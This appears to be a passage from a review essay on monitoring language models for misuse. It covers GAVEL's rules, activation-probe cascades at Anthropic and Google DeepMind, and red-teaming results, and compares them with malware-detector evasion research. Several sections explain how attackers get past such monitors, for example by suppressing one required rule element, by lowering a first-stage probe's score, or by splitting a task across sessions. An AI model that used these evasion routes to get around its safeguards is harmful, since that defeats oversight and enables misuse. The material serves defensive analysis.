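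Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of each conversation, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they converted each AUROC into a distance between the two groups, d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a distance of about 3.35, and 0.70 gives about 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add, and length accounts for about 95% of the total squared distance.

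That share may be somewhat too high. The second comparison included only conversations of at least six turns, which by the reported percentages left about 640 of some 5,200 successful attacks, and these late successes may resemble failures more closely than early ones do. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact share, since a monitor that relied on one experiment's turn limit would be of little use outside it.

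The AUROC was still 0.61, above chance, with only the first two turns, while Llama Guard, a language-model monitor that judges content, performed at chance with the first four.

Named features made this audit easy to start, because "number of turns" is an obvious feature to question. But an auditor who only deleted that feature would have kept a monitor with the same flaw in a differently named feature. Exposing the problem required an experiment that held length constant, and a defender who guessed that length mattered could run the same experiment on an opaque monitor.

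### Repair without retraining

When an audit finds a fault in one of GAVEL's rules, an operator can rewrite the rule without changing the model or the detector, as long as the existing elements can express the correction. The detector has to learn a new element before any rule can use it. For a test on deceptive medical marketing, in which a model promotes a service while pretending to give neutral advice, the team wrote a rule with elements such as Healthcare and Promoting that are not among the original 23. The new rule caught 73% of the deceptive dialogues with a false positive rate of 1%, while GPT-4, which judged only the text, caught 24% with no false positives.

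The team also released a tool that uses language models to propose elements and rules from a written description of the misuse and to generate the training texts. On outside datasets, rules made this way caught 97% of examples of political risk but only 76% of requests for phishing guidance. Automation makes the repair faster, but the phishing result suggests that a person should test the new rule before relying on it.

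Evidence about repair in practice comes from older security tools, where people have maintained readable rules for years. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced the histories of 6,859 rules that search computer logs for signs of intrusion. The rules came from two public collections, the community project Sigma and the software company Splunk's collection. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of the rules at least once. For those rules, the median time to the first change was 60 days in Sigma and 148 days in Splunk's collection.

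Repair is routine, but an attacker who reads a faulty rule on the day it appears may have weeks or months to use it. Repairs also do not always improve a rule steadily. Between a quarter and a third of the rules alternated between changes that caught more attacks and changes that raised fewer false alarms. Maintainers can see and adjust that trade-off, but they cannot eliminate it by editing the rule.

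Writing such rules does not seem to require rare expertise. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) had 60 people write network detection rules in competitive workshops, and three experts from a security operations center also took part. Prior experience had little effect on the quality of the rules. Many rules that passed the visible tests did worse on hidden ones, which included newer and more complex attacks. A person who writes a rule from a few examples can overfit to them, much as a trained classifier can.

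### How shared rules have held up

Rozenfeld and colleagues model their rule sharing on Snort and YARA. Snort checks network traffic against readable rules, and YARA does the same for files that may contain malware. Defenders exchange rules for both, so one organization can learn from an attack on another. In slides on GAVEL, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) complain that AI developers lack this exchange and solve the same problems in isolation. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reported that the researchers were presenting the method at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference, and aimed to create an open collection of elements and rules.

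GAVEL's elements and rules are easy to share because the elements are example texts, the rules are a few words long, and neither is tied to a particular model. The team used the same texts and rules with four models from different developers. Each operator still has to train a detector on its own model's activations, so two operators who share every rule could have detectors that make different mistakes. In the mimicry test, a conversation that gets past one detector might not get past the other, although nobody has measured this for GAVEL.

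Shared YARA rules have a mixed record. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) examined 8.4 million rules from 1,853 public repositories and found that only about 94,400 were distinct. Ten authors accounted for 80% of all adoption. Rules took a median of 4.2 years after first appearing to reach another repository, and a copy does not change when the author corrects the original. The rules averaged above 99 out of 100 on automatic checks of their form, but many raised false alarms or missed malware when run on real files. One widely copied rule produced 1,337 false alarms, a problem that testing it on ordinary software would have revealed.

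Even when a rule is readable, therefore, people may not read it. Curated collections did better, and one security company's feed showed no delay. *GAVEL*'s proposal seems to need similar curation, with someone responsible for testing contributions and sending out corrections.

Updating rules quickly matters for some threats but hardly at all for others. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined 42 incidents at a working security center. Rules no more than a week old helped detect seven of them, and in four of those no other rule contributed. Yet a rule last updated in 2014 had also helped detect incidents while creating very little work. It described the general structure of the web addresses that a malware family used, so it still matched new addresses of the same form.

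Sharing rules helps attackers too, because they can test their attacks against public rules in private. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tried to evade 292 Sigma rules whose text they could read. They fully evaded 110 and partly evaded another 19, or 44% in total, and the harmful action still worked in each case. They consider it practically impossible to write rules that cover every variation.

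The same exercise also helped defenders. Uetz and colleagues found 12 rules that did not detect what they were meant to, and maintainers fixed four because of their feedback. They also trained a classifier on the rules and on ordinary activity, to catch events that resemble a rule without matching it. It caught 70% of their evasions and raised no false alarms on four weeks of data from a network with more than 50,000 users. Defenders can therefore use the public rules to cover many of the rules' own gaps, but this requires adding a learned classifier, which is not itself a readable rule.

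Sigma's rules match particular strings, which an attacker can often write another way. GAVEL's elements are meant to capture what the model is doing, whatever words it uses. In tests on four of the nine categories, a detector trained only on English examples caught between 86% and 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. The 44% figure is therefore a reason for caution about publishing rules, not an estimate of how often attackers would evade GAVEL.

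### Opaque classifiers may have short rules too

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) weakens one reason a defender might still prefer an opaque classifier, the hope that attackers will find it harder to understand. The paper's method takes language models trained to classify text and translates their internal states into words from the models' own vocabulary. Each word becomes a variable that is on or off for a given text. The method keeps the variables whose frequency differs most between the classifier's two verdicts, then fits a short rule that predicts the verdict from them.

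Across six two-way tasks, including spam and toxicity, a rule with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and a rule with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. The 16-variable rules reproduced 98.3% of decisions for spam, 90.5% for toxicity and 75.0% for sarcasm. Most of the information was not in the literal words. For example, a variable named "amazing" could be on for a text that did not contain the word.

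These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, not accuracy. Agreement is also lower on the classifier's mistakes, where an auditor needs it most. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the 16-variable rules agreed with only 66.2% of the wrong verdicts, so an auditor who studied the extracted rule would miss about a third of the mistakes. GAVEL, by contrast, makes its decisions using the same rules that an auditor would read.

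Gao, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules for safety classifiers could in principle help adversaries probe decision boundaries. They answer that the extracted rules approximate one particular model and do not give exact recipes for evasion, and that defenders can use them to find spurious cues before deployment. In one of their comparisons, a small model trained to copy the classifiers' verdicts directly, with no rule or named variables, agreed with them 92.8% of the time. The best version that used the extracted rule agreed 93.3% of the time, and the two did not differ significantly on any task. An attacker who can collect enough of a classifier's scores may therefore get a good surrogate without seeing a readable rule.

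### Does avoiding the elements spoil the misuse?

The hardest case for this view is an attacker who tries to get harmful help without triggering the elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues call this a "CE-level jailbreak" (CE stands for "cognitive element") and leave it to future work. They expect such jailbreaks to be difficult because the elements are part of what makes the misuse work. For example, a scam that depends on a threat becomes ineffective if the model never makes one.

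GAVEL was tested against three disguises, with GPT-4 as a text-reading monitor for comparison. Averaged over the nine categories, GAVEL caught 94%, 94% and 95% of the disguised misuse, while GPT-4 caught 23%, 56% and 84%. The first two disguises exploited weaknesses of monitors that read the text, so they provide little evidence about attacks designed for GAVEL. In the third, the attacker knew that a monitor was present but not which elements it used. None of the attackers had the feature list, so the tests don't measure how well GAVEL withstands attackers who know its features.

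GAVEL's rules do block one tactic from the mimicry literature. None of the nine published rules contains a NOT, so nothing an attacker adds to a conversation can stop a rule from firing once the detector has recognized its elements. Filler helped against pH because it changed the sequences of system calls the detector checked. Against GAVEL, filler can help only by keeping the detector from recognizing an element.

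An attacker can lower a rule's score by leaving out something the rule requires. When a rule requires several elements, GAVEL can compute the score as the geometric mean of their probabilities. If two elements are each at 0.9, the score is 0.9. If the attacker gets one down to 0.1, the score drops to √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, even though the other stays at 0.9. The attacker therefore needs to suppress only one required element, and can read the published rule to see which ones are required.

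How much an attacker loses by avoiding a rule's elements depends on the rule. A phisher has to ask the reader for something, so the elements in the phishing rule are hard to leave out, and the rule accepts any one of three. The tax rule requires both Threaten and Taxation, with no alternative to either. In the third test, GAVEL did worst on tax scams, catching 71% of them while GPT-4 caught 91%. Someone reading the rules would have checked this category for weakness first, though one weak category among nine does not prove that the rule's structure was to blame.

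The argument that avoiding the elements ruins the misuse applies only to the attacker's original plan. Like Wagner and Soto's attacker, a scammer who cannot use a threat may switch to a scam that does not need one. The argument also holds only if the detector recognizes an element whenever it is present. An attacker who fools the recurrent network can keep the threat, the payment request and everything else that makes the scam work.

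## The view that a small monitor is safe only as one layer

Large AI companies do not expect a small monitor alone to stop an attacker who knows its features. Anthropic describes the classifiers that guard its Claude Fable 5 model as "one piece in a broader set of safeguards" that also includes access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. In such a layered system, a small monitor uses little enough compute to screen every conversation, and checks that need more compute examine those it flags. Whether those checks still help against someone who has learned to evade the small monitor depends on how the operator connects them.

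### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a first monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a second that uses more. In an invented example, an operator handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse. The first monitor detects 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations, so it passes on 900 harmful conversations and 49,950 harmless ones. The second detects 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it catches 855 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 500 harmless ones.

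| Arrangement | Misuse caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Conversations the second monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 900 | 49,950 | 0 |
| Second monitor alone | 950 | 9,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 855 | about 500 | 50,850 |
| Cascade, after evasion cuts first-stage detection to 30% | 285 | about 500 | 50,250 |

With the cascade, 63% of flags are correct, compared with 9% for the second monitor alone and under 2% for the first. The second monitor reads only a twentieth of the traffic. But the cascade catches less misuse than either monitor would alone, because it flags a conversation only when both monitors do, so an attacker has to evade only one of them.

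The cascade's detection rate is the share of misuse that the first monitor passes on to the second, multiplied by the share of those cases that the second monitor catches, so it can never exceed the first monitor's detection rate. If evasion cuts first-stage detection to 30%, the cascade catches 285 of the 1,000, and even a perfect second monitor would catch only 300. The operator might not notice, since the number of conversations reaching the second stage falls by only about 1%.

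The example probably assumes too low a false positive rate for the second monitor. The harmless conversations that reach it already looked suspicious, so it is likely to flag them more often than harmless conversations in ordinary traffic.

Operators can compensate for a weak first stage by lowering its threshold. A first-stage flag only triggers a second look, so a false alarm uses some compute but does not bother the user. Passing on about 20% of traffic instead of 5% would roughly quadruple the second stage's workload, but an attacker would have to push the first score lower to avoid being flagged. That may not be hard, since the blended attacks on PAYL got past stricter thresholds too.

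### Anthropic's cheap first stage

Anthropic's interest in small monitors began with cost. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect requests for help with biological weapons. One candidate in their paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, was a linear activation probe.

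Averaging the probe's output over the whole prompt worked badly because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long text. The team therefore gave each token its own score s between 0 and 1 and kept a running average, E = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × (previous E), starting from zero. The prompt's score is the highest value E reaches. If the first four tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, E peaks at 0.69. Adding 96 more tokens that score 0.1 would lower a plain average from 0.5 to 0.12, but the peak would stay at 0.69. An attacker therefore can't lower the prompt's score by adding harmless filler at the end.

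This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put its running cost at 0.1% of the monitored model's, an illustrative figure because the true costs are confidential. They then used it as the first stage of a cascade, in front of a classifier as large as the monitored model. The cascade costs C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. With C₁ at 0.1%, C₂ at 100% and f at 5%, the total is 5.1%, nearly all of it from the second stage. In the experiments, such cascades cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

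At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The probe and the classifier made different mistakes, so the probe screened out more false alarms than real attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that this gain may disappear if attackers can reliably avoid triggering the first stage.

None of their tests involved such attackers. Some of the test prompts came from red-teamers, people hired or invited to break a system, but they had attacked other models, without knowledge of the probes or access to them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that adaptive testing would be needed before deployment. They also point out the weakness in the arithmetic above: if an attacker gets the weak monitor to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the strong one.

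### Constitutional Classifiers++

The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), did include attackers. It describes a series of systems that guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A constitutional classifier is a language model trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of what is and is not allowed.

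The earlier generation used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and attackers had found ways to make each side look harmless on its own. The new system replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with the input. This was harder to evade but used 50% more compute, so the new system used a smaller language model to screen traffic first. The smaller model read all the traffic and sent only about 10% of it to the exchange classifier, so it accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute.

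In the final system, a linear probe replaces the smaller model. It reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a similar probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

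z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

These are scores before conversion to a probability, like the sum z in the clinical monitor. Combining them worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, apparently because a probe and a language model make less similar mistakes than two language models do. But combining them also means that lowering the probe's score helps an attacker even after escalation. Suppose the classifier gives an exchange a score of 1, and the system refuses when the combined score z is above zero. With a probe score of 1, z is 1 and the system refuses. If the attacker lowers the probe's score to −1 and the exchange is still escalated, z is −0.1 and the reply goes through.

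Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions from each system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute relative to the earlier generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
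| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well supported. In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to Claude Opus 4.0's compute. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is measured against the 0.38% rate of the version published in 2025. Compared with the earlier generation in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less.

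The evidence on robustness is encouraging but more limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered. But the comparison between systems rests on very few successes. At the earlier generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. With substantial effort and automated tools, expert red-teamers outside the main program did find attacks that got every question answered despite the cascade of two language models.

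The red-teamers also only sent queries to the guarded model, so the experiment did not measure what an attacker could do with a copy of the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output, which would make a probe a good choice for the first stage, but the experiment did not test this separately.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention a different kind of first stage at OpenAI, a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology. It must send many harmless biology conversations to the second stage, but an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent, which is presumably harder.

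### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper one are flagged, and a language model decides only the cases in between. Unlike in the simple cascade, an attacker who can fool the language model but not the probe may therefore still be caught. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold still passes without reaching the language model.

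Google DeepMind found that using a probe and passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. At another setting, this combination outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many users. A monitor can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks, as the following miss rates show.

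| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

For the last row, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each attack in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe, and a second model checked that the replies were still harmful. An earlier method that used feedback was not significantly better. Some of the 42.5% would score between the two thresholds and go to Flash, but those that the probe scored as clearly harmless would not. Google DeepMind concludes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The company still deployed probes in Gemini, which makes sense if the probe is one layer among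 several.

The small monitor is sometimes the stronger one. The Gemini probe did better than Flash on very long prompts and published jailbreaks, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% detection for a probe and 72.7% for a language model reading the text. A cascade with a single threshold loses this advantage when the second stage overrules a correct flag from the small monitor.

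*Beyond Linear Probes*, a 2026 conference paper, builds a cascade into a single probe. The probe is a polynomial, which is a linear formula plus higher-order terms. It computes only the first terms for clear cases and adds the rest for ambiguous ones. On two large safety datasets, it matched or outperformed small neural-network probes of the same size, and it is easier to interpret. But all its stages use the same activations, so an attacker who makes those activations look clearly harmless would get past the probe at the first stage.

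### Checks that do not depend on the first stage

Suppose the operator in the example adds a separate review that finds half of all misuse, whether or not the first monitor flagged it. Before evasion, the cascade catches 855 cases and the review finds half of the other 145, for a total of about 928. After evasion, the cascade catches 285 and the review finds half of the other 715, for a total of about 643. Evasion now reduces the total by 285 cases instead of 570. The review raises its own false alarms. The calculation also holds only if misuse that the first monitor misses is no harder for the review to detect than other misuse.

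The same reasoning applies to a monitor with published features, such as GAVEL. Attackers can learn from its feature list how to avoid the monitor, and doing so also avoids any later checks that run only on what it flags. The list doesn't show them how to avoid checks that run beside the monitor and use other information. The cascades above provide no direct evidence about a monitor with named features, because their first stages were probes or language models.

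The operator can also, at little expense, send a random sample of the conversations that the first stage passes to the second monitor. In the example after evasion, a 2% sample would include 14 of the 700 cases that the first stage missed, and the second monitor would catch about 13. Catching so few is a poor defense, but it would warn the operator that the first stage was missing a lot.

Sampling does not help when no single conversation looks harmful. A user can divide a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks and spread them over many sessions. *Magnet* (2026) describes this as the main weakness of current misuse detection, because a monitor that starts afresh with each session cannot detect the overall goal. It recommends tracking what each user has obtained over time, whatever the intent appears to be.

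Another proposal is to test a batch of traffic instead of one exchange at a time. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses a two-sample test to check whether a collection of prompts has the same distribution as traffic known to be free of attacks.

Suppose an internal feature is active in 2% of harmless prompts. In a batch of 1,000, about 20 prompts should activate it, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If 40 do, the batch is about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected count, even though no individual prompt is remarkable. If those 20 extra prompts were mixed into a batch of 100,000, the standard deviation would be 44 and nobody could notice them. The paper names this dilution as one of the main difficulties.

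The proposed test works on the model's hidden states and learns which features to compare, so the operator does not have to guess them. It returns a score for the batch, along with the features that made the batch unusual, which a reviewer can inspect. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. Like Forrest's system-call detector, it needs only examples of normal behavior. An attacker who knows this can try to stay close to normal on average or send fewer prompts, but either approach limits how many attempts they can make.

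### What providers do at the level of accounts

Grouping traffic by account reduces the dilution but requires the operator to keep the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since June 2026 the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for business customers whose data it previously did not retain. The company explains that some attacks, such as hundreds of attempts at the same request, become visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

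Many customers in regulated industries could not accept this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's staff. This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer itself is the attacker.

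OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of model refusals, classifiers (some of which read activations) and offline detection. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitors are given more context. An attacker who needs many tries to get past the first monitor may therefore face a stricter system before succeeding. Neither company reported how much misuse its account-level checks catch, so the 50% in the example is a placeholder.

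### Updating after an incident

Providers also expect to repair their monitors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Amazon researchers used prompts to bypass the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not report what the researchers knew about the classifiers or how often the method worked, but it did say that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for all users.

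In just over two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, which, like Wagner and Soto's original attack script, is a poor guide to what an attacker will try next. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor bypass lets through only those requests. It is also creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

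Revisions can also make a monitor less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier over several weeks, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Each revision makes an attacker's surrogate of the old classifier less accurate, but it can also reopen an old gap. OpenAI therefore reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that its current safeguards still stop them.

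## Whether an attacker can change the features and keep the harm

The mimicry literature and the case for readable rules differ first on how freely an attacker can change a monitor's features. If a harmful input can take on any feature values, an attacker can learn exactly what to imitate from a published feature list. If some features are part of what makes the input harmful, as Rozenfeld and colleagues argue for GAVEL's elements, an attacker who knows them still can't drop them without losing the harm.

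The most direct tests of this use malicious PDF files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) attributes the format's place as the most studied of its kind partly to the threat it posed. Infected PDFs were the most dangerous type of infected document from 2010 to 2014, so many groups built detectors for them. The format is also easy to modify and complex enough to hide code in. PDFs suit this research better than conversations do because anyone can open an altered file on an isolated computer, called a sandbox, and see whether it still does harm.

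### Three detectors of malicious PDFs

A PDF file is a set of linked objects that hold text, images or scripts. Keywords in each object determine how a PDF reader handles it, and some make the reader run a script as soon as the file opens. Maiorca and colleagues point out that harmless files use these keywords too, so finding one is only weak evidence that a file is malicious.

The detector PDFRate uses 202 features defined by hand, mainly counts and metadata, including the file's size, author name, creation date, and the number and position of certain keywords. SL2013's features describe the file's structure. Each feature is a path, a chain of links from the root of the document to an object, and is 1 if the file contains that path and 0 if not. SL2013 uses the 6,087 most common paths in a collection of about 659,000 files. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing, and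 the latest version has 961 features.

None of the three analyzes what an embedded script would do. Maiorca and Biggio (2017), in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*, thought this would make such detectors easy to mislead, because an attacker can build a malicious file from objects that resemble those in legitimate files. Fogla and colleagues had made much the same criticism of PAYL's byte counts.

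### Changing numbers and changing files

A feature-space attack changes feature values directly, while a realizable attack produces a real input that still does what the attacker wants. Anyone can enter the top scores of 3, 3, 5 and 4 into the clinical monitor's formula and get a pass, but this does not show whether a student could write an off-task message that earns those scores.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) describes two ways feature-space attacks can mislead. First, some combinations of feature values cannot occur. Adding an object to a file makes the file larger, for example, so an attacker can't add an object and shrink the file with the same change. Second, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. An attacker can add a lot of inert material without affecting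 the attack, while removing one script keyword may disable it. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that changing a real program tends to also change features the attacker did not mean to touch.

Researchers still simulate attacks in feature space because it is much faster. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed simulated and real attacks on malware detectors. A simulated attack took 0.002 seconds per example, and an attack that altered a working program took 45 seconds. The difference matters for adversarial training, in which a defender attacks a detector many times and retrains it on the results. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the few defenses that have consistently shown robustness in experiments. A defender would therefore like to know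 whether training on fast simulated attacks protects against real ones.

### Four detectors against a search attack

Tong and colleagues tested SL2013, Hidost and two versions of PDFRate. PDFRate's designers documented only 135 of its features, so the team used a reimplementation with just those. One version kept the features as numbers, and the other recorded only whether each number was zero.

The main attack was EvadeML, a program that creates variants of a malicious PDF by inserting, deleting and swapping objects in it. It receives the detector's score for each variant but no other information about the detector. A sandbox checks whether each variant is still malicious, and EvadeML builds the next generation from the most promising ones, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants. Tong and colleagues ran it on 100 malicious test files and counted how often it failed to evade the detector.

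EvadeML failed on 16 of the 100 files against SL2013, and on 2 each against Hidost and the numerical PDFRate. Hidost did worse than SL2013, its predecessor, even though its designers had merged paths partly to make evasion harder.

EvadeML failed on every file against the binary version of PDFRate, which Tong and colleagues call one of their great surprises. An ordinary test would not have predicted this, since both versions of PDFRate had an AUROC above 0.999 on files that nobody had altered to evade them. The binary version probably held up because an attacker can easily change a numerical feature by raising a count from 2 to 50, but this leaves a binary feature at 1. To change the binary feature, the attacker has to remove every instance of something or add the first one.

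### Features that the attack needs

A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the harmful function. The path to the object that holds a malicious script is a natural example. The author field helps to separate ordinary malicious files from harmless ones, but it is not conserved. Tong and colleagues attribute such differences to attackers' "laziness", which an attacker can easily correct. A conserved feature need not look suspicious, and one of the conserved features in SL2013 is the path to the document's pages.

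The team identified conserved features by experiment. They deleted one object at a time from a malicious file and opened the result in the sandbox. If the attack still worked, they ruled the feature out. If the attack failed, they restored the file, replaced the object with one from a harmless file and tested again. They kept the feature only if the replacement also stopped the attack.

Different malicious files need different objects, so the team combined the results with a vote. They dropped a feature if the files that didn't need it outnumbered those that did by at least three to one. A feature that 11 files needed and 29 did not would stay on the list. "Conserved" therefore means that a substantial share of the attacks in the sample depended on the feature, though some attacks may not.

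The lists contained 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of the binary PDFRate's 135. The method works only for features recorded as present or absent, so the numerical PDFRate has no list.

Tong and colleagues trained a detector on eight features from SL2013's list, all of which the attack needs. EvadeML failed to evade it with any of the 100 files, but the detector made too many errors on ordinary files to be practical. At a false positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of the malicious files. A detector with a single feature, whether the file contains a script, also resisted EvadeML and missed 14% at the same false positive rate, so the other information in the eight features reduced the miss rate by only three percentage points.

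The equivalent detector for PDFRate, which used four features, fell to 0% robustness against a different attack. Tong and colleagues exploited a flaw in the program that extracts PDFRate's features, so that it missed keywords that were still in the file and still worked. The attack required no knowledge of the classifier's weights or scores. It also did not disprove that the features were conserved, because the file still used all of them. A detector can fail to measure a feature even when the harm depends on it. The same can happen in GAVEL, where a network has to recognize the elements.

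Tong and colleagues tried to find conserved features without a sandbox by picking the features that best separate malicious files from harmless ones. They used a standard statistical method that forces a classifier to use few features. When they set it to keep eight of SL2013's features, only three were conserved, and the resulting detector was not robust. To get all eight conserved features, they had to let the method keep 510 features. The method selects whatever distinguished past attacks from harmless files, and past attackers had no reason to hide most of those differences.

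Qwen-Scope also picks its features by how well they separate toxic from clean text. This method gives no reason to expect that changing the features would remove the harm, though changing them may do so.

### Conserved features as a constraint

Conserved features were more useful for training a larger detector. Tong and colleagues repeatedly attacked the detector with malicious training files, added the successful evasions to the training data and retrained it. Retraining on EvadeML itself worked well but required running every variant in the sandbox.

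For the cheaper version, they simulated an attacker who looks for feature values x that minimize

Q(x) = f(x) + λ × c(x_M, x).

Here f(x) is the detector's score, x_M is the original malicious file's list of features, and c is the squared distance between the two lists. With binary features, c is the number of features changed. The team usually set λ to 0.005. In an invented example, a file scores 1.2 and the attacker can lower its score to −0.6 by changing 40 binary features. Q falls from 1.2 to −0.6 + 0.005 × 40 = −0.4, so the simulated attacker makes the change.

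This formula does not require the attack to stay harmful. The simulated attacker can delete the script, in which case the detector learns to treat a harmless combination of features as malicious. Tong and colleagues therefore added the condition that the conserved features keep their original values. The table gives each version's evasion robustness against EvadeML.

| Detector | Unmodified | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated attacks | Retrained on simulated attacks that keep conserved features |
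|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

For the two structural detectors, the condition closed most or all of the gap between low-compute and high-compute training and reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy. AUROC stayed above 0.999 for SL2013 and at about 0.998 for Hidost, although both lost some detection at very low false positive rates.

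The choice of conserved features matters, but nobody has fully explained its effect. When the team protected only the features that involve scripts, as an expert might, SL2013 did even better, at 100%, but Hidost reached only 53%.

These results make the method look slightly better than it is. Tong and colleagues found the conserved features by deleting and replacing objects and checking the results in a sandbox, and EvadeML searches for evasions in much the same way. The sandbox could also reliably recognize the 100 test files as malicious. Tests with other attacks are therefore more informative, and in two of those attacks the attacker knew the features.

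One of them, MalGAN, sees only the detector's verdicts and trains a neural network to add features to a malicious file until the detector classifies it as harmless. The detectors retrained with conserved features resisted it in every case, while most of those hardened against EvadeML resisted it in none. Tong and colleagues did not build the resulting files, but they consider doing so straightforward because the attack only adds material. The other, a mimicry attack, merges a malicious file's features with those of the files that the detector rates most benign. In most cases it got past the numerical PDFRate hardened against EvadeML, but the binary PDFRate retrained with conserved features resisted it. Training against one real attack can therefore produce a detector that resists only that attack.

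The retrained binary PDFRate caught 98% of the files that had defeated the four-feature detector. Those files hid the conserved features from the extraction program, so the retrained detector must also have used other features. Tong and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

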